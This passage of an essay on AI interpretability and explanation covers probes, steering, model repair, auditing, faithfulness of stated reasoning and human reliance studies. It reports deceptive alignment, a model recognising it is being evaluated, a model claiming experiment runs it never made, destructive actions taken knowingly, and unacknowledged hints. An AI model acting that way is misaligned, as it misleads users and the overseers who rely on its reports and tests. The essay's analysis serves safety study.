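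The probe may have learned which words go with hazards. It already had an AUROC of 0.96 at layer 0, where the model has done little or none of its processing, and the remaining layers added only about 0.02. This suggests that much of the information is in the vocabulary of the cases, and that the probe learned how to use it from the physicians' labels. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained on the text alone would help settle this. Without that comparison, the result is good evidence that the hazards are recognizable from the text, but much weaker evidence that Qwen had recognized them and failed to act.

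### Which internal states does the reply depend on?

Basu and colleagues say their results suggest "fundamental limitations" of steering a model while it runs, but Woodward's test suggests a narrower conclusion. The probe and the list of hazard features showed which activations *correlate* with hazards, but not that the reply depends on those activations, so there was little reason to expect that changing them would correct the reply.

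In Steerling, for example, 99.92% of the concept activations were below 0.01. The concepts the researchers changed had an average activation of 0.053 when the model detected the hazard and 0.051 when it missed it. Basu and colleagues infer that the concepts contribute very little to what the model does. Lee and colleagues describe a more successful case. Koh and colleagues built a model that assesses knee arthritis from X-rays through concepts that medical experts chose. When experts corrected the concepts, the model's predictions improved significantly. A likely reason for the difference is that the knee model's predictions depended on its concepts.

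The result for the sparse autoencoder is harder to interpret. The researchers trained its 16,384 features on 62,662 activations, fewer than four per feature, all from the same 400 cases. On average, 1,455 features were active at once, which is not very sparse. The autoencoder had 3,695 features associated with hazards, but a feature that responded to the physician's writing style would also have counted as one of these.

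Setting the top features to new values did not change any reply from detected to missed or the reverse, and neither did changing random features. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The change may also have been too small, or a software fault may have kept it from reaching those layers. To rule out these last two possibilities, the study would have needed a case in which the same procedure did alter a reply. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder trained on more text might isolate hazard features better.

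The experiment is a good reason not to assume that someone who can read a property from a model's activations can also correct its output. But it is weaker evidence about what a developer could do with an explanation of the mechanism, because none of the four methods started from one.

Circuits come closer to such an account, but researchers usually use them to study how a model succeeds. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested whether circuits also explain models' natural errors. Circuits found by hand, and those from most automatic methods, explained these errors poorly and often preserved mainly the correct behaviour. If a circuit gives the right answer where the whole model gives a wrong one, it has left out the cause of the error, which the developer is looking for.

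### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers ran into a related problem several years earlier, when they tried to correct individual facts. The methods ROME and MEMIT change some of a model's parameters so that it gives a new answer, for instance about which city a landmark is in. A natural way to choose which layer to edit is to find where the model stores the fact. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, tries to do this by disrupting the subject's name with noise and then restoring internal states to see which ones bring back the right answer.

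*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the success of an edit was essentially unrelated to where causal tracing located the fact. ROME and MEMIT edited layers 4 to 9 successfully, even though tracing often located the facts in other layers. The result held for several models, datasets, editing methods and ways of locating facts.

Causal tracing can correctly identify which states matter to an answer and still be a poor guide to which parameters to change. It changes activations during one run, so it shows what would happen if those activations were different, whereas editing changes parameters for every later run. Similarly, a flow meter can show which pipe supplies a tap, but dye added at any of many points upstream would colour the water.

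### Repairs that worked

Recent studies have more encouraging results. In *Where Does Weight-Space Programming Help in Repairing Vision Models?* (November 2026), an AI agent diagnosed faults in image-processing models and tried to repair them by editing the models' parameters. The researchers judged each diagnosis before they saw how well the edited model performed.

| Diagnosis | Models repaired |
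|---|---|
| Correct | 115 of 124 |
| Partly correct | 8 of 25 |
| Wrong | 0 of 13 |

A correct diagnosis named both the mechanism and the location of the fault. In the nine cases where a correct diagnosis was not enough to fix the model, the agent could not calculate how to reverse the fault or reversed it only in part. In another 21 runs the model had no fault, and the agent did not edit it.

Some faults may be easier both to diagnose and to repair, so these figures alone do not prove that diagnosis made the repair possible. But when the researchers gave a script the correct fault type, the script did at least as well as the agent. This supports their view that diagnosis is the hard part and the edit is easy.

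An edit could reverse the faults in this study. The asthma rule was different because the pneumonia model had accurately learned a pattern in its records, so there was no damage to undo. Before anyone could repair the model, someone had to decide that it should have learned something else.

*RESCUE* (2026) addresses errors that language models make repeatedly in mathematics and medicine. It searches for a small circuit in the model's MLP layers that is associated with the errors, then retrains only that circuit's parameters. Switching off such circuits improved performance in two models with about 8 billion parameters each. Woodward's test requires this kind of evidence, which the probe in the triage experiment did not provide.

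On a set of varied school mathematics problems, *RESCUE* improved accuracy by up to 27 percentage points more than LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of added parameters. It also did 4 points better than a simpler version of its own search, and the models largely kept their other abilities. The search uses reference solutions and checks the models' answers against them, so the developer has to know which answers are wrong before the search starts, but doesn't have to work out what the circuit computes. Developers can apparently repair some errors if they know where the causes are, even with only a partial account of the mechanism.

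A repair also has to work on inputs other than those used to find it. Lee and colleagues describe a success called Sieve, in which strengthening a model's features for regular expressions (patterns used to search text) made it better at code that needed such patterns. But they also cite a feature for refusing requests that researchers found using chat conversations, which did not carry over to text from the web. A developer who relied on such a feature could fix an error in testing and see it return in use.

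### Auditing a model that behaves well

A developer who wants to correct an error knows at least one thing the model does wrong, but an auditor may not know of any. Suppose two models refuse every harmful request in a test. One would refuse such requests anywhere, while the other refuses only when the input resembles a test. The auditor wants to know what each model would do if the input didn't resemble a test, which is the kind of what-if question Woodward describes. The auditor can't answer it from the test results, because they are the same for both models.

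*Understanding AI from the Inside* gives "deceptive alignment" as one reason for studying mechanisms. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training and testing only because that serves some other aim. According to the survey, standard measures such as red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, do not reliably catch such failures. But the survey also says it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for finding them, and it warns that a partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence.

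A model can also do well for bad reasons without deception. Lee and colleagues discuss tests in which a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In popular datasets, models could often give the right answer after seeing only one of the two sentences. But later research found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily rely on this shortcut, so discovering that a shortcut would work does not show that a model uses it.

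Lee and colleagues propose settling such cases by using interpretability as a form of evaluation. An auditor who knew which mechanism produced the answers could predict where it would fail and design tests for those situations, which would be much better than choosing tests by intuition. But they judge that no method yet meets all three of their standards for claims about a model's internals, which are that the claims be reproducible, falsifiable and predictive. They rate probes as reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable or predictive. In their assessment, sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, concept bottlenecks (models like Steerling) fail on prediction, and methods based on attention fail on all three.

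Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that the mechanistic approach will ever get there. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following every molecule. Their main argument concerns compression and goes roughly like this:

1. The parameters of an advanced model take up terabytes.
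2. An explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long.
3. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably replace the model with something far simpler.
4. So an explanation that people can grasp will leave a great deal out, including the unusual cases in which risks often arise.

This is a strong argument against relying on a short explanation to guarantee that a model is safe, but a much weaker one against using a short explanation to repair a particular error. A fault can have a short description even if the machine does not. The broken calculator described earlier got most of its sums wrong, all because it never carried. It is unclear whether most errors in large models have such short descriptions, and the limited success of steering in the triage experiment suggests that some do not.

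Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's poor results. One method for making saliency maps produced almost the same maps after researchers replaced parts of the model with random numbers. Google DeepMind needed months to find neurons involved in a single task in its Chinchilla model, and those neurons worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025 the company gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns on this work as "roughly nonexistent" and recommend spending less on it. That description is now too harsh given the repairs reported in 2026, though those repairs involved fairly small models.

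Lee and colleagues share many of these complaints. They report that changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once, that the same change has different effects on similar inputs, and that different features can appear to control the same behaviour. They conclude that researchers should make claims precise enough to be proved wrong. Hendrycks and Hiscott instead want to start from a higher level, and prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers using this approach look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.

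But representation engineering also reads and changes a model's internal states, so its findings are diagnostics too. The separator vector in the triage experiment, a similar method, did better than the other methods but still left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected. The two sides disagree about the level at which to look for causes, but neither suggests that an auditor can do without knowing the causes.

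### Internal evidence in Anthropic's safety audits

AI companies already use this kind of evidence when they assess new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers the abilities and risks of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently clever model could fool tests of its behaviour, and describes an attempt to learn about the model's intentions from its activations.

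The method uses a natural language autoencoder, a network that turns the activations at one token into a description in words. Another Claude-based system read transcripts with these descriptions and looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had written or went beyond it. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

In one test, a simulated user spent many months talking to the model and became heavily dependent on it. The model behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and repeatedly suggesting that they turn to a therapist and people in their life. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the descriptions of the model's activations included "reward-model scoring example" and "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated".

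In another case, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one version "wins decisively" in its runs. It hadn't run any code and had no tools to do so. The descriptions of its activations at that point included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

An auditor could tell that the second claim was false without the activations, since the transcript showed that the model could not have run the game. The activations add evidence about whether the model represented the claim as false while making it. This matters because a model that confuses what it has done with what it has planned probably needs a different remedy from one that knowingly invents results. In June 2026, Anthropic had reported something similar about Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis indicated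 that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

Several things limit these findings. The activations all came from an early snapshot of the model, which may differ from the one Anthropic released. Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts as concerning, so they do not show how common the patterns are. A Claude model did much of the analysis of another Claude model and might share its blind spots. A network generated the descriptions in words, which could be wrong or suggest more than the activations contain. Anthropic did not consider any of the patterns a sign of significant misalignment.

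The evidence from the emotional support test also does not show why the model behaved well. A model that represents a conversation as a test might treat the user the same way without that representation. To find out, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the behaviour changes.

Anthropic had tried this with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). When researchers inhibited the representations associated with being tested, the model became modestly more likely to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator of a service. Results on other evaluations changed little.

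Anthropic gave two interpretations of the result. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, because part of its good behaviour depends on treating the situation as a test. Or checking whether a request is a test may be one of the ways it detects misuse. It would then do this in real use too, and inhibiting the representations removed something that normally protects users. The result fits both interpretations, but only the first is a reason to trust the tests less. Mowshowitz thought it should be fairly easy to find out which is right. One way would be to check whether the same representations are active during genuine attempts at misuse, and whether the model refuses less often when they are not.

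## Can the reasons a model states serve as the explanation?

Auditors look inside a model partly because its words may not match what it is doing. Most users can only ask the model why it gave an answer. The reply may include reasons to think the answer is right (a justification), which bear on the questions of truth and belief. It may also include an account of what led the model to the answer, which bears on the question of cause.

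A stated reason can be both a justification and a report of cause. When ChatGPT Health advised the man with asthma to wait, it gave his ability to speak in full sentences as a reason to discount a warning sign. A doctor can judge this as a justification by considering whether patients who speak in full sentences may still be in danger. To judge it as a report of cause, a developer would have to find out whether the advice depended on that detail, for instance by deleting it from the message. The stated reason could pass either test and fail the other. For example, Claude said it had carried the 1, which is a correct way to add but apparently not the method it had used.

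### AI-written proofs

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean is built around a small trusted program, the kernel, which has to accept every proof.

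A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the result. They worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had recently set out in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the statement in Lean match the theorem as mathematicians understand it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement and not some other one?
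4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the checker?

Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Lean's main library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. None of this required knowing Claude's activations, and the checkers would have accepted the same code from a person.

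A human reader usually has to check whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a faulty Lean version that covers all "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it still compiles as a statement. Checking a proof therefore depends on a standard of correctness that someone has to supply and read carefully.

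In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed the code covered more, but a reader who heard that the paper "comes with Lean code" might easily assume it did.

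The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. The conclusions may still be true, but these arguments don't establish them. A reader could find the error in the text without access to the model, and could reject the arguments without knowing why the model made it.

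### Believing a theorem without knowing why it is true

Some proofs show both that a theorem is true and why. The sum of two odd numbers is even because each is one more than an even number, and the two extra ones make a pair. Anyone who follows this proof knows why the sum is even, whether a person or a model wrote it.

Nobody has yet followed the Riemann proof in this way. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge published no readable version. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first said the written proof was more than 250,000 pages long, then said that this was a joke and the real figure was 60,000.

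De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that the code is not a proof because a proof has to be intelligible to people and give them insight. Hempel distinguished the epistemic question of why anyone should believe a claim from the question of why it is true. The checks give about as strong a reason to believe the hypothesis as anything could, but they do not give people an explanation of why it is true. De Toffoli and Duede make a good case that mathematicians want that explanation too, but refusing to call the code a proof does not weaken the grounds for believing the hypothesis.

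Readability doesn't guarantee correctness either. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) mentions a 940-page draft proof by a human author that appeared at about the same time. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants his colleagues to put more effort into digesting proofs, until each result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". If somebody finds such a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it will explain why the hypothesis is true, probably without any reference to Claude's activations.

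### Hints that models leave out of their reasoning

A reader can check the steps of a written proof, but a report of cause describes something the reader cannot see. Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and it is tempting to read this as a record of how they got there. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. A common test has four steps:

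1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. Ask the same question in a new conversation, adding a hint such as "Hint: B".
3. Keep the questions where the answer changes to B, because the hint probably caused the change.
4. Check whether the model acknowledged the hint.

In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with hints. They found that the models acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time, according to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026).

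The result also depends on which text the researchers read. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared the reasoning that models write before answering with the answers they then give to the user. Three models mentioned the hints almost only in their reasoning:

| Model | Hint mentioned in reasoning | Hint mentioned in answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

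These figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search. Still, the gap is so large that a user who saw only the answers would rarely have learned about the hints.

However, a model can mention a hint without stating that the hint influenced its answer. For example, it might write that the user seems to prefer B and then present B as the result of its own calculation. This may be one reason why two ways of scoring the reasoning disagreed. A Claude Sonnet model classified 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, while a combination of text patterns and another model classified 82.6% as faithful. The disagreement was largest, at 43 percentage points, for hints that encourage a model to agree with somebody.

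Hints may also be an unusually hard case, because a model can copy one without any written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Emmons and colleagues and Von Arx, who found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. In a long calculation, for instance, the model may have to write down an intermediate result and read it back later, in which case the text helps cause the answer. But the paper also cites Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

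### Do stated reasons predict other answers?

Researchers can also test whether a stated reason helps someone predict what the model will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first model's answer for a related case, with or without the explanation. The explanations helped predict the answers of every model tested. The study also found that models have an advantage in explaining themselves, which suggests that their explanations draw on information an outside observer lacks.

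This is consistent with the results on hints. Suppose a model usually relies on a patient's cholesterol and gives that as its reason. Its explanation will help predict most of its answers, but if a doctor's remark in the message swayed one answer, the explanation would be misleading about that answer. The prediction test gives stronger support for explanations as summaries of a model's tendencies, which are useful for judging reliability, than as accounts of particular answers.

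### Training models to describe their own computations

If models don't report causes accurately, developers may be able to train them to. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran standard interpretability methods on a model, treated the results as correct, and trained a copy of the model to state them in words.

One task was to predict the result of activation patching. While the model completed "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replaced an internal state with one from a run on "Rome is the capital of". The trained copy had to predict whether the output would change and, if so, to what, such as "Italy". In another task, the model answered multiple-choice questions with hints, and the copy had to predict whether and how the answer would change without the hint. The table shows how often predictions about Qwen3-8B were exactly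 right.

| Model making the prediction | Patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The researchers chose the hints so that about half of them changed the answer. Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. The training made a large difference, and the copy of Qwen did better than another model with the same training.

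In a third task, the trained model had to describe which inputs activate a given feature of Llama-3.1-8B. Another language model scored each description by comparing it with an existing label. The trained copy of Llama scored 76 out of 100, while reusing the label of the most similar feature in the training data scored 58.5.

The standard of accuracy is better for some of these tasks than for others. For patching and hints, the researchers had made the change and seen the result. For features, the standard was a set of labels that were themselves hypotheses. Li and colleagues found that the trained model's descriptions predicted a feature's activations slightly better than the labels it had learned from did.

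The researchers attribute part of the success to "privileged access", meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model could. But an older version of Llama and a version trained to follow instructions each scored 77 on features, about the same as the copy's 76. A much larger Llama model scored 64, or 74 after the researchers trained a layer to translate between the two models' activations. Much of the advantage may therefore come from having similar activations, which closely related models also have.

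The training also does not make a model's ordinary replies faithful. The copy answers specific questions about a change that researchers could make, but a user who asks "why?" has not said which of many possible causes to test. Because training alters the copy, the copy is strictly speaking describing the original model, not itself. Li and colleagues say that people must always check such descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

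### Are people's explanations any better?

As Cappelen and Dever point out, people explain their decisions without knowing about their neurons. A loan officer might say, "I refused her because she had missed a payment." This explanation is about the content of the officer's thinking, and most people would accept it. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, observes that explanations can stop at background knowledge that people share. The officer doesn't have to explain why banks care about missed payments.

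Several philosophers conclude that AI models should not have to meet a higher standard. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues suspect that the demand for transparent algorithms rests on an exaggerated idea of how transparent people are. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People often do not know what actually led them to a decision, and afterwards give reasons that make it look rational.
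2. Their listeners usually accept these simplified reasons and don't ask for a complete causal account.
3. The workings of AI models are no more hidden than those of people.
4. So simplified reasons should be enough for AI models too.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that giving a reason often prompts people, but not AI systems, to think and act in ways that confirm what they said. A loan officer who attributes a rejection to a missed payment may feel bound to treat the next applicant with a missed payment the same way, and colleagues may object if the officer doesn't. So the stated reason can become a fairly good guide to later decisions even if it wasn't the real reason for the first one. The paper also warns that when an AI system gives reasons in the same form, people may wrongly assume it is committed to them in the same way.

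This reply is strong if the listener wants to know what the officer will do next, but weak as an account of what caused the original decision, because sticking to a reason from now on does not make it the cause of an earlier decision. People also hold themselves to the reasons they state only some of the time.

Models differ from people here partly because of how developers run them. A chatbot's stated reason can influence later answers in the same conversation, but it normally has no effect on conversations with other users. Li and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to behave as their explanations describe. That would give stated reasons a role similar to the one they have for people, although the original explanation might still be false.

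It is also reasonable to expect more of models because their explanations can be checked in ways that people's can't. A developer can easily run a model again with one detail of the input changed, as the tests with hints do, but nobody can make a loan officer forget an application and decide again. This would justify holding models to a higher standard even if people and models were equally bad at explaining themselves.

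### Models as teachers

People also explain things in conversation, by finding out what the other person has misunderstood. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that models do the same. Over several turns, the model would infer what the user knows and use this to help the user understand the model. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internals.

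One of their examples builds on research in which grandmasters learned chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. A model could find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then design puzzles that teach a new concept step by step. The player can test the concept by playing, so the lesson can justify certain moves whether or not the model's own play depends on that concept.

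Conversation about the model itself is harder to check. Kim and colleagues imagine researchers talking to a model while they alter its internal states, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with evidence the researchers could see. The idea is attractive because it uses diagnostics to test what the model says, but it is still hypothetical.

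The proposal relies on the model's cooperation, and Kim and colleagues accept that inspective methods may be better for detecting deception. It would also be hard to evaluate because each user's replies change what the model says next, so researchers would struggle to repeat a conversation or compare two methods fairly. Kim and colleagues recommend also measuring results on a practical task, such as whether developers debug a model faster.

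### Trusting a record instead of a reason

A user may not need a stated reason. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors can be justified in believing a medical algorithm's results if the algorithm is reliable, even if nobody can follow how it works. Evidence of reliability includes tests against known results and a history of successful use. But they think a doctor with good grounds to believe a result must still consider what it would be right to do.

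This seems correct about belief, since a patient can reasonably trust a blood test without understanding the chemistry. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, notes that even science done entirely by people never removes all uncertainty, because any inference from past cases to new ones may be wrong.

The weakness of the view is that a test record covers only certain kinds of cases. Suppose a system has passed 1,000 tests without an error. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of this record would be (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls below 5% once *p* is above about 0.3%. The record is therefore good evidence that the system is wrong at most about 0.3% of the time, provided that new cases resemble the tests. If 2% of next year's patients have a condition that never came up in testing, the system could be wrong about all of them, and nobody could tell from the test record.

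The test of ChatGPT Health provides a real example. None of the 128 replies to textbook emergencies recommended too little urgency. A tester who had tried only those emergencies would use the same calculation to put the error rate below about 2.3%, though that limit is too low because many of the replies were to variants of the same case. But about half of the replies to the other emergencies recommended too little urgency.

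A defender of Durán and Jongsma can answer that the tests should have covered asthma, and that a good record is broken down by type of case. But a tester can sort cases into types in endless ways, and knowing which types matter requires some idea of what the system's success depends on. That idea is already part of an explanation of why the system is reliable. So a record can justify belief without an explanation, but deciding how far the record applies to new cases often requires one.

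### When the stated reason must be the real one

If readers can check a justification, it usually doesn't matter whether it was what produced the model's answer. A student who follows a correct proof learns why the theorem is true, even if the model reached the answer another way and wrote the proof afterward.

Whether a model accurately describes how it reached its answer matters when its justification depends on that description. In Anthropic's audit, the model's only reason for believing that one version of a computer opponent was better was a set of test runs it had invented, so a reader who learns that the runs never happened has no reason left. Similarly, a model's statement that it searched the medical literature or double-checked a dose supports its answer only if it did so.

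The real reason for a decision also matters when some reasons are wrong to act on, even if another reason could justify the decision. Suppose a bank's neural network subtracts 40 points from Ana's score for a missed payment and another 40 because she was born abroad, leaving her 30 points short of a loan. The bank tells her that the missed payment was the reason. She did miss a payment, the bank's policy allows it to refuse people for that, and she would have got the loan without the missed payment. But she would also have got it if she had been born in the country, and she can't learn that from the bank's explanation.

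## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

A justification that readers could check does them little good if they accept it without checking. To see what people do, researchers give them advice from an AI model, some of it right and some wrong, and vary what comes with it, such as an explanation. They measure how often people accept the right answers and how often they accept the wrong ones. An explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it widens the gap between these rates, because raising both equally just means that people have become more trusting.

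In early studies, people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that this had happened only where the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, so people could have improved just by agreeing with it more often. They ran new studies on three datasets, using an AI about as accurate as the participants. People who received its advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve their decisions further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

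In a 2023 randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians received AI advice, some of it deliberately biased. The biased advice made their diagnoses less accurate, and adding image-based explanations did not prevent this.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight hard questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw responses from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which the researchers had prepared using real AI services. Theta's answers were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without three links to sources. The explanations justified the answers but did not report what caused them.

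The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The first gap is negative because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers were often the ones people already leaned towards. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, so the explanations had some use. But when Theta was wrong, participants who saw an explanation got only 17.2% of the questions right, compared with 21.8% without one, and were more confident in their answers. They also rated the justifications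 for wrong answers (5.51 out of 7) about as highly as those for right answers (5.52).

Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers by about six points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten. If half the answers had been right and half wrong, participants would have been correct 52.6% of the time with sources and 44.5% with only the answer. They clicked on a link in only about 28% of the cases with sources. Some wrote that they had overruled Theta when a source contradicted it, while others said that links made an answer more credible just by being there. The links in this experiment led to real, relevant pages. Worse sources might not have had the same benefit, since *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support.

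Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted wrong answers less often with these explanations than with consistent ones or none. This is suggestive, but it rests on three questions, and the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random.

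### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Chatbots increasingly show users some version of the reasoning they write before answering. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether this helps people judge answers to problems they cannot solve themselves. High school graduates, in five groups of 25, each judged eight answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering institutes. Four of the eight answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

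| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against the answer improve people's judgment. Participants who saw the full reasoning accepted wrong answers as often as those who saw only the answer, but accepted many more right ones. Their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as with arguments on both sides and better than the 53.8% with the answer alone. Arguments on both sides would still be the better choice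 where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

The study also asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the real reasoning traces. Participants' sense that they understood the process was therefore a poor guide to whether they had seen any of it.

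In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment from November, the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. With a richer display of the advice, people accepted 77.4% of the right advice instead of 67.8%, and overrode 35.4% of the wrong advice instead of 43.8%. The gap between right and wrong advice accepted hardly changed, from 11.6 to 12.8 points. Overall accuracy still improved:

plainer display: 0.75 × 67.8% + 0.25 × 43.8% ≈ 61.8%

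richer display: 0.75 × 77.4% + 0.25 × 35.4% ≈ 66.9%

This happened because the AI was usually right. If only 40% of its advice had been right, the same change in behaviour would have lowered accuracy from 53.4% to 52.2%. A developer who measured only overall accuracy might conclude that the richer display had helped people spot errors.

However, people in this experiment could have scored 75% by accepting every answer, so agreeing more often was a sensible strategy. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that researchers should judge reliance by what a person could reasonably expect beforehand. If someone is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 99.999% of the time, following the AI when unsure is appropriate, even when it turns out to be wrong. That is a fair way to judge the person, but it doesn't address how an explanation could help someone catch the rare error.

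### Fok and Weld on verification

Fok and Weld consider a person who receives a recommendation on a single case and has to make the final decision. They argue that an explanation improves the decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation.

Their main example is a maze. The AI's answer is whether there is a way through, and its explanation is a marked path. Finding a path may take a long search, but anyone can check a marked one by following it. If it runs through a wall, the person knows not to rely on it and can search the maze alone. A bad path does not prove that there is no good one, but the check still saves a lot of work whenever the AI is right.

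Whether an explanation lets people check an answer depends on the task as well as the type of explanation. Suppose an AI highlights the words that mattered most to its answer. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted source, those words are enough to check the answer. But if the question is whether a film review is positive, and the AI highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

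When people can verify answers, even an AI that is usually wrong can help them. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80% of images correctly, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always let the person tell whether it is right. The person accepts the AI's answer when it is right and works alone on the rest, which raises their accuracy from 80% to 82% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82).

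To support the theory, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments:

| Tasks | Did the explanations allow verification? | Did people with the AI beat both people and the AI alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes, but they did so without explanations too |
| 5 | Yes | Yes |

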